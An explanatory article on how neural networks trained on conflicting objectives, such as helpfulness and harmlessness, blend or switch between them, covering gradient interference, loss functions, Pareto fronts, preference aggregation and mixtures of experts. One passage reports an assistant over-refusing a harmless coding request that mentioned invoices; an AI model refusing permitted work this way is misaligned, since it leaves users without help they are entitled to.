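# Averaged compromise and context-gated switching in neural networks trained on conflicting objectives

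## What it means for a network to blend or to switch

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output. Developers often train a single network on several objectives, which sometimes call for incompatible outputs. For example, they train chat assistants to answer requests but also to refuse harmful ones. As Murray, Qi and colleagues point out in *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), a model cannot both refuse and fulfil the same request.

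A network trained on two conflicting objectives can, broadly, either blend them or switch between them. If it blends, it produces something in between wherever the objectives disagree. If it switches, it uses signs of which objective applies to follow one on some inputs and the other on the rest. The two can look much alike in the network's behavior.

### Two objectives, one set of weights

An objective is what training optimizes, expressed as either a reward to raise or a loss to lower. A loss is a number that measures how far the network's outputs fall short of what the developers want. Training usually lowers the loss by gradient descent. An algorithm calculates how fast the loss would rise if each weight were increased slightly (the list of these rates is the gradient). It then changes all the weights by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times.

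For two objectives the simplest recipe adds the two losses, L₁ and L₂, and descends the sum. With θ for the weights, g₁ and g₂ for the two gradients and η for a small step size, each update is

θ ← θ − η(g₁ + g₂)

To a first approximation, this update changes L₁ by −η(‖g₁‖² + g₁·g₂). The squared term always lowers L₁, but when the gradients point more than a right angle apart, g₁·g₂ is negative and tends to raise it. For example, if a single weight has g₁ = 1 and g₂ = −3, the sum is −2, so the weight goes up, L₂ falls and L₁ rises. Interference is this harm that an update made for one objective does to another.

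*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) argues that opposed gradients do damage when one is also much larger than the other and the loss surface curves steeply. A step then improves the dominant task less than expected and worsens the weaker one more than expected. Opposition alone is not a problem, on this account, because the sum of the gradients still gives a downhill direction for the total loss. The paper's remedy removes from each gradient the component that opposes the other. *Recon* (2023) later reported that corrections of this type make opposed gradients only slightly less common, and in some cases more common.

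Two objectives conflict when they call for different outputs on the same input, or nearly the same one. Interference requires only that they share weights, so opposed gradients do not prove that the objectives conflict. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) took its refusal gradients from harmful prompts alone and its ability gradients from general benchmark questions, then measured how far the two point apart in each attention head, one of the many parallel units inside a language model. Both objectives are compatible with refusing the harmful prompts and answering the benchmark questions, so where the gradients oppose each other, the objectives are interfering through shared weights. Such interference is common. *NeuronGuard* (2026) reports opposed gradients in a large fraction of steps when developers train an existing model further on a user's data and on safety data together.

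In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models, networks that score an assistant's replies to provide its training signal. Specialist models learned from judgments of either helpfulness or harmlessness, and mixed models learned from both. Of the test items that at least one specialist got right, the mixed models got on average only 57% right on helpfulness tests and 62% on harmlessness tests. These results are poor, since random guessing would get half right on items that pair a good reply with a bad one. Nearly half of the neurons that the researchers linked to the two objectives served both. When they copied activity into these shared neurons, first from a helpfulness specialist and then from a harmlessness specialist, the mixed model moved in opposite directions.

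On one set of adversarial items, however, the mixed models scored 21%, close to the helpfulness specialists' 23% and far below the harmlessness specialists' 74%. So interference can end with one objective dominating, which is neither blending nor switching.

### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Blending, or averaged compromise, means giving an output between those that the conflicting objectives favour. It comes naturally when outputs are numbers. *Mixture Density Networks*, a 1994 technical report, explains that a network trained to minimise squared error gives roughly the average of the targets for each input, and the average of several correct values need not be correct. A robot arm can often reach a cup with its elbow up or down, but averaging the two sets of joint angles may make it miss. An assistant that blended might give half the steps of a dangerous recipe, which would be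 little use to the person asking but would still reveal some of the method.

The same averaging has a different result when the output is a choice among categories, because the average of the targets is then a set of probabilities. Language models, for example, give a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. A model trained on equal numbers of answers and refusals to one request could reproduce both as a probability mixture, choosing at random to answer half the time and refuse half the time, with no single reply falling between the two.

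The idea of a compromise action has a more muddled history. It comes from work on drive arbitration, the process by which an animal with several needs decides what to do. Tyrrell (1993), in *Computational mechanisms for action selection*, wanted artificial creatures to be able to choose an action that is best for no single need but best for all of them together. Crabbe (2005), in *On Compromise Strategies for Action Selection with Proscriptive Goals*, noticed that Tyrrell and others had used the phrase for two different things. For example, an animal that needs food and water might have a rich feeding ground to its left, a good water hole to its right, and a third place nearby that offers a little of each. Walking in a direction between the feeding ground and the water hole is a blend, and may take the animal to neither food nor water. Going to the third place is a different behaviour, and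 the one that should be called a compromise action.

For an assistant, the third option is a refusal that comes with a safe offer. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) reports scores for two replies to a request for a phishing website that collects personal data. A bare refusal scores −5.06 for helpfulness and 18.50 for harmlessness. A refusal that offers guidance on doing things legitimately scores 11.81 and 12.31, which is nearly 17 points higher for helpfulness and about 6 lower for harmlessness. Developers have been moving towards this kind of reply. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI replaced a yes-or-no refusal boundary with a reward that penalises unsafe content by its severity and gives credit for indirect help. In GPT-5, this shifted replies from flat refusals towards partial answers and safe redirections.

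In context-gated switching, a network follows one objective on some inputs and a different one on the rest, depending on a cue. A cue is any feature of the input or situation that indicates, reliably or not, which objective applies. Yu and colleagues give the network a perfect cue, a task label. Because the label is part of the input, two objectives never apply to the same input. An assistant gets no label and has to rely on the wording of the request. The gate is the part of the network that turns other parts on or off depending on the input. Designers build a gate into a mixture of experts, which is a network made of several subnetworks. In other networks, a gate has to form during training.

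A network can also combine blending and switching. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the boundary between complying and refusing but turns refusals into explanations and constructive alternatives, so the model switches between a full answer and a compromise action.

### Varying the cue

One can test whether a network blends or switches by gradually changing a cue from one context to the other and plotting the network's responses. Neuroscientists have long designed experiments this way. Ostojic and Fusi (2023), in *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity*, describe tasks in which subjects classify a face that morphs from a monkey's into a human's, and tasks in which a separate cue determines which of two features of a stimulus is relevant.

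To test whether an assistant blends or switches, one could write eleven versions of a request about opening a lock, with requesters ranging from a tenant shut out of her own flat to a man who mentions that the neighbours are away. One could then sample a hundred replies to each version, score every reply for how much help it gives, and plot all 1,100 scores.

If the assistant blends, its replies to a moderately suspicious version of the request cluster around a middling score, and that score falls gradually as the request grows more suspicious. With a probability mixture, the replies form two bands, full answers and refusals, and only the share in each band changes. If the assistant switches, nearly all replies are full answers up to some version of the request and nearly all are refusals after it. The inputs near that border make up the transition zone. A compromise action forms its own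 band, but seeing it requires a separate score for each objective, because a reply with half the method and a reply with a locksmith's number may score the same on helpfulness.

Plotting averages would hide the difference between blending and switching in this test. An even mixture of full answers and refusals has the same mean as a steady half-answer. Averaging many requests that each have a sharp step at a different point also produces a smooth slope that looks like blending.

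Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, ran essentially this test on a small language model of about 86 million weights. They trained it on ten tasks, adding 0 through adding 9, with worked examples of only one task in each prompt. Then they put examples of adding 2 and of adding 6 into the same prompt and varied the proportions. With equal shares, the model gave each of the two answers a probability of about one half, and the probabilities tracked the shares as they changed. The model had also learned to add 4, so it could have given a blended answer, but it gave that answer almost no probability. This is a clear case of a probability mixture. Given equal numbers of examples of several tasks, the off-the-shelf models Llama-3 70B, Qwen-1.5 72B and GPT-3.5 also spread their probability over at least two of them, but with marked preferences.

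### What to ask about a switch

Once a plot shows a step, we still need to find out which cue triggers the switch, how sharp the switch is, and what the network does when the cue is missing or ambiguous.

The cue may not be the one the developers had in mind. Murray and colleagues report that Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 refused a harmless request for computer code, apparently because it mentioned invoices and vouchers. This is over-refusal, the rejection of a harmless request, usually one that resembles a harmful request. The example also shows a weakness of the cue-variation test. Varying the stated purpose of that request while keeping the financial words might have produced a flat line, which shows only that the feature being varied is not the cue.

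Sharpness is how narrow the transition zone is. In *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025), two worked examples that use the minus sign for addition (7 − 4 = 11 and 5 − 2 = 7) changed every leading model tested from answering 5 to answering 11 on "8 − 3". Two examples are too few to show the shape of the transition. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) filled prompts with up to 128 exchanges in which an assistant answers yes-or-no questions in character, for example as a narcissist, and tracked the probability that the model would also answer in character. The probability rose slowly, then fast around one half, then levelled off. They attribute this to examples adding evidence on a log-odds scale, where a steady rise produces an S-shaped curve in probability.

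So even a genuine switch has a transition zone in which the same prompt can produce either output. Within that zone a switch is a probability mixture, and the two differ in how much of the input range the zone covers. The misfires that Murray and colleagues collected seem to come from such a zone. When they sampled each prompt 100 times, the misplaced behaviour generally appeared in tens of per cent of the replies, and small changes in wording made little difference.

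An ambiguous prompt can lead a network to follow one rule instead of blending several. *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* found that when the examples in a prompt fitted several rules, some models answered 23 to "15 − 8" and others answered 70, and it attributed the choice to habits from earlier training. With no cue at all, the choice depends only on such habits. Two assistants could agree on every plainly innocent and every plainly harmful request and differ only on requests without a clear cue, which one answers by default and the other refuses.

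### One aim or several

Whether a trained system blends or switches affects what it seems to pursue. A policy that blends at fixed weights seems to pursue one combined aim. In an example from *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026), a weight of 0.8 on harmlessness produces a flat refusal to write a sexual scene, while equal weights produce a refusal with an offer to write a romantic one. Similarly, with the phishing scores above, a weighted sum favors the bare refusal only when harmlessness has more than about 73% of the weight. People who compromise can be just as consistent. In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, roughly six in ten of those who chose intermediate compromises never violated a standard test of whether one consistent ranking could explain a person's choices.

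A single weighted sum of helpfulness and harmlessness can produce a policy that switches, because the full answer has the higher total when a request is innocent and the refusal has the higher total when it is dangerous. Such a policy may resemble one with several aims, each applying in different contexts. Better evidence of separate aims would be a change in the exchange rate between the two objectives, with a point of harmlessness worth much more helpfulness in one context than in another.

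## Which outcome the training objective favours

An ideal learner has unlimited data, can represent any function of its input, and always gives the output with the lowest expected loss, which statisticians call the Bayes act. Real networks fall short of this ideal, but it shows which outcome the loss favours, separately from the effects of training. Depending on the loss and the information in the input, the Bayes act may average the conflicting objectives or switch between them according to context.

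### One cue, two targets

Suppose objective A calls for an output of +1 and objective B for −1. The learner sees a cue that points to A, and the cue is right with probability q, its reliability. Under squared error, an output y costs on average

q(1 − y)² + (1 − q)(1 + y)²

which is lowest at y = 2q − 1. With a worthless cue (q = 0.5) the best output is 0, a perfect blend. At q = 0.9 it is 0.8, and it reaches 1 only when the cue is never wrong. If the cue points to B with the same reliability, the signs reverse, so a cue that is right 90% of the time moves the output between 0.8 and −0.8. That is mostly a switch, with some blending left in it. The error that remains is 4q(1 − q), which is 1 at q = 0.5, 0.36 at q = 0.9 and 0 at q = 1. No learner that has only this cue can do better.

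Absolute error gives a different result. For an output y between −1 and 1, the average loss is 1 + (1 − 2q)y. This is a straight line in y, so the loss is lowest at +1 when q is above 0.5 and at −1 when q is below 0.5. A cue that is right 51% of the time therefore produces the same output as one that is always right. When q is exactly 0.5, every output in the range has the same average loss.

The best single forecast depends on how error is measured. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) explains that it is the mean of the possible outcomes under squared error and their median under absolute error. The choice of measure can therefore reverse the ranking of two forecasters. In a simulation of 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price, a forecaster who always gave the true mean had an average squared error of 5.07, against 7.61 for one who forecast 0.05 every day.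 But the second forecaster had a slightly lower average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97.

At q = 0.9, the best output is 0.98 if the loss is the error to the power 1.5, and 0.35 if it is the error to the power 4. The more heavily a loss penalises large errors relative to small ones, the closer the best output is to the midpoint between the two targets.

Language models are mostly trained to minimise log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct output. If the only possible outputs are +1 and −1, and +1 is correct with probability q, the expected log loss is lowest when the model gives +1 a probability of q. The result is a probability mixture with weight q. The outputs a user sees depend on how developers draw them from this mixture. At q = 0.9, random sampling gives −1 one time in ten. Always taking the more probable output produces a hard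 switch at q = 0.5, as training on absolute error does.

### When the middle pays

How well a compromise between two objectives works depends on how quickly the value of an action falls as it moves away from what each objective favours. A thermostat set halfway between two people's favourite temperatures usually suits both fairly well, but a train ticket to a station halfway between their destinations doesn't get either of them where they want to go.

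For example, suppose an action a ranges from −1 to 1, with objective A's optimum at 1 and objective B's at −1. Each objective gives a reward of 1 − (d/2)^k, where d is the distance from the action to that objective's optimum. For any k, each objective gives 1 at its own optimum and 0 at the other's, so the average reward is 0.5 at either end. With k = 2, the reward falls slowly near each optimum, and the midpoint earns 0.75 from both objectives. With k = 1/2, the reward falls fastest near each optimum, and the midpoint earns only 0.29 from both. With k = 1, every action has the same average reward.

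If A has weight w and B has weight 1 − w, the best action with k = 2 is 2w − 1, which rises smoothly from −1 to 1 as w increases. With k = 1/2, the best action is 1 when w is above 0.5 and −1 when it is below. This is the cue problem with the weight in place of the reliability, because the payoff lost at k = 2 is the squared error divided by four. So if a cue shifts the weight between the objectives, a learner with k = 2 adjusts its action smoothly, while a learner with k = 1/2 switches from one extreme to the other when w crosses 0.5.

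Biologists use the same rule to explain why some populations consist of generalists and others of a mix of specialists. *Adaptability of non-genetic diversity in bacterial chemotaxis* considers bacteria that face two environments. A single intermediate type does best when the trade-off between them is mild, but a mixture of two specialists does better when it is severe. *Phenotypic heterogeneity in lag reflects an evolutionarily stable bet-hedging strategy* finds that for a trade-off between growth and lag time the change is abrupt, and wherever a mixed strategy is best, it consists of extreme specialists. These populations hedge by having different members do different things, which corresponds to a probability mixture because no individual has to read a cue.

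If the case with k = 1/2 also includes a compromise action that scores 0.7 on each objective, that action is better than both extremes when A's weight is between 0.3 and 0.7. Outside that range, the best action is the one favoured by the more heavily weighted objective. An ideal learner would therefore take the compromise action when the cue is ambiguous and one of the extremes when the cue is clear.

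### The Pareto front and the weighted sum

Payoffs and losses from several objectives are easier to compare on a graph with one axis for each objective. In *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (Lin, Zhen and colleagues, 2019), one solution dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of results that no other solution dominates. In the payoff example, every action from −1 to 1 gives a result on the front, because any move that helps one objective hurts the other. The front bulges outward through (0.75, 0.75) when k = 2 and sags inward through (0.29, 0.29) when k = 1/2.

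To pick one point on the front, developers usually multiply each loss by a fixed weight and minimise the total, a method called linear scalarization. All results with the same weighted total lie on a straight line. Minimising the total means sliding that line towards better results until it touches the front for the last time. The line can touch the front where it bulges outward, but not inside a sag. Weighted sums therefore reach only the convex parts of the front, as Lin and colleagues note, however many weightings a developer tries. On the sagging front above, every weighting ends at an extreme.

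Chebyshev scalarization combines losses differently, by minimising the largest weighted loss, and *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) notes that it does not share this limit. But reaching the sag does not always give a better result. With equal weights and k = 1/2, the Chebyshev method picks the midpoint, which gives each objective 0.29. Choosing between the two extremes by coin toss gives each objective 0.5 on average. The midpoint is better only if something rules out a random choice, such as a requirement that neither objective ever gets zero.

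### What capacity can and cannot remove

The shape of the front depends on what the network can represent as well as on the objectives. Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) worked out this dependence for a simple linear network in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*. All the tasks receive the same inputs. A shared layer turns each input into a few numbers, and the count of these numbers is the layer's width. Each task has its own output head, a separate set of weights that turns the shared numbers into that task's prediction. The loss is squared error, and they assume that no task's best prediction is a weighted sum of the others'.

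If the shared layer is at least as wide as the number of tasks, every task can reach its own lowest loss at once, so the front shrinks to a single point that is optimal under any weighting. If the layer is narrower, the tasks have to share its limited capacity. Hu and colleagues solved the two extreme cases, a width of one and a width one less than the number of tasks. In both, the achievable results form several curved surfaces, and a balanced solution can lie in the valley where surfaces meet, where no weighting has its optimum.

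In a network of width one, weighted sums can reach the whole front only if the signs of some tasks' best predictions can be flipped so that no two tasks' predictions correlate negatively. For predictions that point in random directions, the chance of this falls exponentially as the number of tasks grows. Hu and colleagues also tested a case that fails this condition, fitting a network of width one to predict three torques from robot data under 100,000 random weightings. The solutions clustered where one or two of the tasks did well. Two algorithms that look for updates that help all tasks at once found balanced solutions that no weighting had reached.

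Their remedy for weighted sums is a randomised network, which uses one set of weights with some fixed probability and a second set otherwise. Its expected losses lie on the straight line between the losses of the two sets, so it spans the sag, and weighted sums can then reach every point on the new front. As with the coin toss in the payoff example, a probability mixture can do better where blending does badly.

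It is unclear how much this matters for large networks. *AutoScale* (2025) cites several large experiments in which plain weighted sums did as well as specialised optimisers or better. Hu and colleagues accept those results and say that existing theory does not explain them. Size may be part of the reason. Hu and colleagues show that a wide enough nonlinear network can also fit every task's training data perfectly, which again leaves no trade-off between tasks on that data. Performance on new data also matters, however. In *Small Towers Make Big Differences*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2020) trained networks of different sizes on two artificial tasks with some shared structure. As they added layers, the Pareto front for new data first improved and then got worse. They suggest that larger models gain less from sharing what they learn across tasks.

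Separate heads matter because they let a network meet both targets. In the example with targets +1 and −1, one head can output +1 and the other −1, so both losses are zero. But someone then has to choose which head to read, and that choice is a perfect cue to which objective applies. A chat assistant sends its user only one reply. For a network that shares all its weights between two tasks, Wang and colleagues show that a trade-off remains however large the network is, because the square roots of the two losses cannot add up to less than the distance between the two sets of targets. In the example that distance is 2. An output of 0 gives losses of 1 and 1, and an output of +1 gives losses of 0 and 4, so the square roots add up to 2 either way. When two objectives call for different outputs, more capacity can help only if the inputs differ in some way that the network could use.

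### When the learner cannot see the cue

Often the cue affects people's feedback but is not an input to the model that learns from it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call any such information hidden context. One example is the identity of the person giving the feedback. Another is the labelling criterion, when developers merge data that annotators labelled by different criteria. For Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, some annotators chose the more helpful of two replies and others the more harmless one, and a model trained on all of the data is not told which criterion each choice reflects.

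With numerical targets and squared error, the earlier result carries over directly. The reliability q becomes the share of the data that comes from A, and the learner gives the average everywhere. Assistants, however, usually learn from comparisons. Annotators pick the better of two replies, and a reward model gives each reply a score so that the model's probability of a beating b is

e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

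where u is the score. This is the Bradley–Terry model. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, and a separate score free to take any value for each reply, the scores rank replies by their Borda count. A reply's Borda count is the average probability that an annotator prefers it to another reply, and it comes from a voting rule of the eighteenth century. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the lowest loss, each reply's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual average win rate. Raising a reply's score raises its predicted win rate against every opponent, so the order of the scores has to match the order of the average win rates.

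The result can go against the majority. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three replies in the order X, Y, Z, and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X. Each row of the table shows the share of annotators who prefer one reply to each of the others.

| Reply | Over X | Over Y | Over Z | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Y | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Z | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

Y wins by 1.4 to 1.2, although most annotators prefer X to Y and most prefer X to Z. The Bradley–Terry scores are 0.31 for Y, 0 for X and −1.24 for Z. With these scores, the model predicts that 58% of annotators would choose Y over X, but only 40% would.

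Y is the compromise action, since everyone ranks it first or second. According to Halpern and colleagues, the Borda count generally favours such widely acceptable replies over divisive ones. Critics object that the rule rewards blandness. If the model's input identified the group it was serving, the model could give everyone their first choice, X for the first group and Y for the second.

The winner also depends on which other options are included. Without Z, X beats Y by 60 to 40. *AllotNet* (2026) gives this as one objection to fitting a single reward to judgments from many cultures. Another is that the averaged reward may be a rule that none of those cultures holds. Halpern and colleagues raise a related problem with near-duplicates. A language model can phrase one answer in dozens of ways, and the number of those versions in the data can change the scores of the other answers.

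Once replies have reward scores, the next stage of training raises the probability of high-scoring replies while keeping the model close to where it started. In the ideal case, this multiplies each reply's starting probability by e^(βr), where r is the reply's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. If X, Y and Z start out equally likely, β = 1 gives Y 51%, X 38% and Z 11%, while β = 10 gives Y 95%. Unrecorded disagreement can therefore produce a mixture of replies when β is low and the same compromise reply almost every time when β is high.

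A small change in how developers prepare the data can reverse the outcome. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers replace a split vote on a pair of replies with the majority's choice before they fit the model. The scores then rank replies by how many head-to-head comparisons each one wins, and X comes first.

Ratings would give yet another answer, because squared error on ratings recovers the average value of each reply. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an assistant for college applicants that could mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of its users have high incomes and lose 1 point from reading about the grant, while the rest gain 10, the information is worth 1.2 points on average. But four out of five comparisons go against it, because each comparison counts equally regardless of how much the user gains or loses.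 The researchers also prove that no method can always recover average values from comparisons alone.

They tested how hidden context affects real reward models by training three on HH-RLHF: one on the helpfulness choices, one on the harmlessness choices and one on both. Each model then scored pairs of replies, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick an assistant into a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful reply higher in 52.4% of pairs, the harmlessness model in 3.7% and the combined model in 25.1%. On ordinary helpfulness comparisons, the three were right 72.6%, 49.5% and 68.2% of the time. The combined model's jailbreak rate lies between the other two, but because it is an average over many prompts, it is as consistent with switching between the objectives from prompt to prompt as with blending them on each one.

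Hidden context should do the least damage where the contexts agree. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) applies the Borda result to pairs of replies on which every group in a crowd has the same preference. In the ideal case, a single reward ranks these pairs correctly. This guarantee depends on being able to set each reply's score independently. A real reward model computes all its scores from one set of weights, and Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a linear model of this kind can rank one reply above another even when every annotator prefers the second.

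### Keeping the alternatives apart

A network can avoid a bad average by outputting a whole distribution. *Mixture Density Networks* does this for numerical answers. The network's outputs set the positions, widths and weights of several bell curves, whose sum describes how likely each answer is. In one test, the data had three separate branches, and some inputs had a correct answer on each. An ordinary network trained with squared error fitted a poor curve between the branches. A mixture density network with three bell curves put comparable weight on each branch in the middle of the range, and nearly all its weight on one branch where only one answer was correct. Taking the centre of the curve with the most weight then gave a good answer for every input, with sudden jumps between branches. The jumps came from choosing a single curve, so a network can produce a sharp switch even when its own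 outputs change smoothly, as they did here.

"Distributional Preference Learning", by Siththaranjan and colleagues, applies the same idea to reward models. Each reply gets a range of possible scores, which should be wide if the reply is helpful but harmful. In one version, judging replies by the bottom 1% of their range cut the rate at which harmful replies won from 32.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. The ranges also help to detect hidden context. In another version, the visible text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but 53% for the two combined.

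More recent work changes the voting rule. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, treat any loss function that learns from many people as a voting rule, whether or not its designers meant it as one. *Differential Voting* (2026) accordingly proposes losses that imitate voting rules other than the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues discuss methods that aim for a maximal lottery, a random choice among replies that no other choice, random or not, beats on average in a majority vote. In the example above, the lottery always picks X, because a majority prefers X to each of the other replies. If majorities preferred X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X by equal margins, it would pick each a third of the time.

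None of these methods gives the learner the missing cue. *AllotNet*, a model of moral judgments about humanitarian aid, comes closer. It has several sets of value weights and a gate that chooses among them based on recorded facts about the situation. This works only to the extent that someone has recorded the relevant facts.

### What a switch needs

If the cue is visible and never wrong, every loss in the first example has the same best output, +1 in A's context and −1 in B's. The choice of loss matters when the cue is ambiguous. If the evidence for A builds up gradually over a series of inputs, as it would in the requests about opening a lock, the best output under squared error follows an S-shaped curve from near −1 to near +1. Under absolute error, it jumps from −1 to +1 at the point where A and B are equally likely. With log loss and random sampling, each output during the transition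 is either +1 or −1, drawn according to the probabilities of A and B.

A loss or payoff that penalises intermediate outputs produces switching only if the input contains a cue to the context. If nothing in the input separates the two contexts, a network trained on absolute error gives the same output in both, the one that suits the more common objective.

The network must also be able to combine the cue with the rest of the input. Let the correct output be x in A's context and −x in B's, where x is a number between −1 and 1 that is as often negative as positive. Let the cue c be +1 for A and −1 for B, equally often and regardless of x, so that the correct output is c times x. A linear network can only add multiples of c and x, however wide it is, and its best output under squared error is 0 on every input, which is a complete blend despite a perfect cue. Four rectified linear units, which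 pass on positive signals and output zero otherwise, are enough to compute the product, because it equals (|x + c| − |x − c|)/2 and each absolute value takes two units. Gradient descent is not guaranteed to find them.

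## How mixtures of experts learn to cooperate or compete

A designer can make that search easier by building a gate into the network. Two linear experts are then enough for the last example, one that outputs x and one that outputs −x, as long as the gate uses c to pick the right one. Training still has to make the experts different and match each to its context. Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues argued in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991) that whether this happens depends on how training measures the error.

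Their aim was to reduce interference, which can make a single network slow to learn several subtasks and poor on new cases. Their system has several separate networks, the experts, which all receive the same input. One more network, the gate, gives each expert i a score sᵢ, and the softmax function turns the scores into proportions:

pᵢ = e^sᵢ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + …)

The proportions are positive, add up to 1 and depend only on the differences between the scores. Scores of 2 and 0, for example, give proportions of 0.88 and 0.12. An expert with a proportion near zero on some case hardly changes when the system gets that case wrong, so it keeps what it has learned about other cases. At the start of training, however, the gate gives all the experts similar proportions, so they all learn from every case.

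### Three ways to measure the error

Let d be the target and oᵢ the output of expert i. The blended error compares the target with the weighted average of all the outputs:

E = (d − Σpᵢoᵢ)²

Suppose the target is 1, the proportions are equal and the experts output 1 and −1. The blend is 0, which is too low, so gradient descent raises both outputs by the same amount. The expert that was already right moves away from the target to make up for the other one. In general, each expert learns to cancel the residual, which is the error the others leave. A change in one expert therefore changes the residual for the others. Jacobs and colleagues expected this coupling to produce solutions in which many experts share each case. In the lecture slides for *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues call this cooperation and warn that it can overfit badly, because the combination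 is much more powerful than predictors trained separately.

The alternative is to read the proportions as odds. The gate picks one expert at random, and training lowers the expected error of that pick:

E = Σpᵢ(d − oᵢ)²

Under this random-pick error, each expert has to produce the whole answer. In the example, the expert that outputs 1 stays the same and only the other one changes. The other experts can affect the size of an expert's correction, through the gate, but not the direction. The gate raises an expert's proportion on a case if that expert's error is below the weighted average of all the experts' errors, and lowers it otherwise. Experts therefore get more training on the cases they already handle relatively well.

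Jacobs and colleagues got better results from a third formula, the likelihood error:

E = −log Σpᵢe^(−(d − oᵢ)²/2)

Apart from a constant, E is minus the logarithm of the probability density that a weighted sum of bell curves gives to the target. Each curve is centred on one expert's output and has a standard deviation of 1, and the weights are the proportions. The later *Mixture Density Networks* relies on the same weighted sum.

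### One update by hand

Suppose the target is 1, the experts output −0.5 and −1.5, and the gate gives each a proportion of 0.5. The pull on an expert is how strongly gradient descent pushes its output upwards, measured as minus the derivative of the error with respect to that output.

With the blended error, the pull on each expert is 2pᵢ times the distance from the blend to the target. The blend is −1, which is 2 away from the target, so the pull on both experts is 2 × 0.5 × 2 = 2. The random-pick error uses each expert's own distance from the target instead, so the pull is 2 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.5 on the better expert and 2 × 0.5 × 2.5 = 2.5 on the worse one.

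With the likelihood error, the pull is the expert's distance from the target times its responsibility for the case. An expert's responsibility is its proportion times e^(−(d − oᵢ)²/2), divided by the sum of these products over all the experts. The exponentials are 0.325 and 0.044, so the responsibilities are 0.88 and 0.12, and the pulls are 0.88 × 1.5 = 1.32 and 0.12 × 2.5 = 0.30.

| Error | Pull on the expert at −0.5 | Pull on the expert at −1.5 | Gap between them after a step of size 0.1 |
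|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Random-pick | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.90 |
| Likelihood | 1.32 | 0.30 | 1.10 |

Of the three errors, only the likelihood error changes the better expert faster than the other experts. The random-pick error at first makes the experts more alike, although it favours division in the end. All three raise the gate's score for the better expert, so in this case they differ mainly in how they change the experts.

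There is little evidence for ranking one of the two competitive errors above the other. Jacobs and colleagues give no figures to support their preference. Jithin S., Anvin Mariya P. B. and colleagues (2026) tried all three formulas in *A Multi-task Mixture of Experts Framework for Malware Classification, Packing Detection*, but they also give no comparison. They chose the random-pick error for experts of identical design, citing its stability, and the likelihood error for experts of different designs.

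If the experts output class probabilities and training uses log loss, blending their outputs no longer discourages competition. The loss is then −log Σpᵢqᵢ, where pᵢ is expert i's mixing proportion and qᵢ is the probability it gives to the correct class. This is the likelihood error for categories. With equal proportions, an expert that gives the correct class a probability of 0.8 has four times the responsibility of one that gives it 0.2.

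### The vowel experiment

Jacobs and colleagues tested the likelihood error on four vowels spoken by 75 people, 50 of whom supplied the training data. The input for each vowel was its first two formants, which are resonant frequencies of the vocal tract. The vowels form two overlapping pairs when plotted by formant, and one pair is the vowels in "heed" and "hid". Each expert could draw only one straight boundary.

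Over 25 runs, a mixture of four experts needed an average of 1,124 passes through the data to reach a fixed error, while an ordinary network with six hidden units and roughly as many weights needed 2,209. A mixture of eight experts needed slightly fewer passes (1,083), and an ordinary network with twelve hidden units needed more (2,435). All four systems classified 88% of the training cases and 90% of the test cases correctly, so the mixtures learned faster but were no more accurate.

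The gate began with equal proportions, so every expert received errors from all four vowels, and all of them moved toward the boundary that a single expert would learn from all the data. Jacobs and colleagues describe this boundary as a type of average solution. Some experts then began to receive slightly more error from one pair of vowels than from the other, and their boundaries diverged. In the run that Jacobs and colleagues plotted, one expert specialized in "heed" and "hid" and two specialized in the other pair. Those two first approached the best single line for their pair, then separated to form a bent boundary that fitted the slightly curved border better. In every run, the gate ended up using only two or three experts.

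This experiment compared mixtures with undivided networks. It did not compare the likelihood error with the blended error, so the argument that the error function causes the division depends on the mathematics and later work.

### Why small differences grow

The example with targets x and −x can be worked out in full. Let the experts output wx and −wx, and let the gate give the right expert for each context a proportion of (1 + g)/2 and the wrong one (1 − g)/2. At w = g = 0 both experts output 0 everywhere and the gate has no preference, which is the average solution. For general w and g, the errors on an input x are

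blended: x²(1 − gw)²

random-pick: x²(1 + w² − 2gw)

Both errors have zero gradient at the average solution, so gradient descent that starts exactly there stays there. But once w is slightly positive, raising g lowers either error, and once g is slightly positive, raising w from 0 does the same. Increases in w and g therefore reinforce each other, and the split begins under either error.

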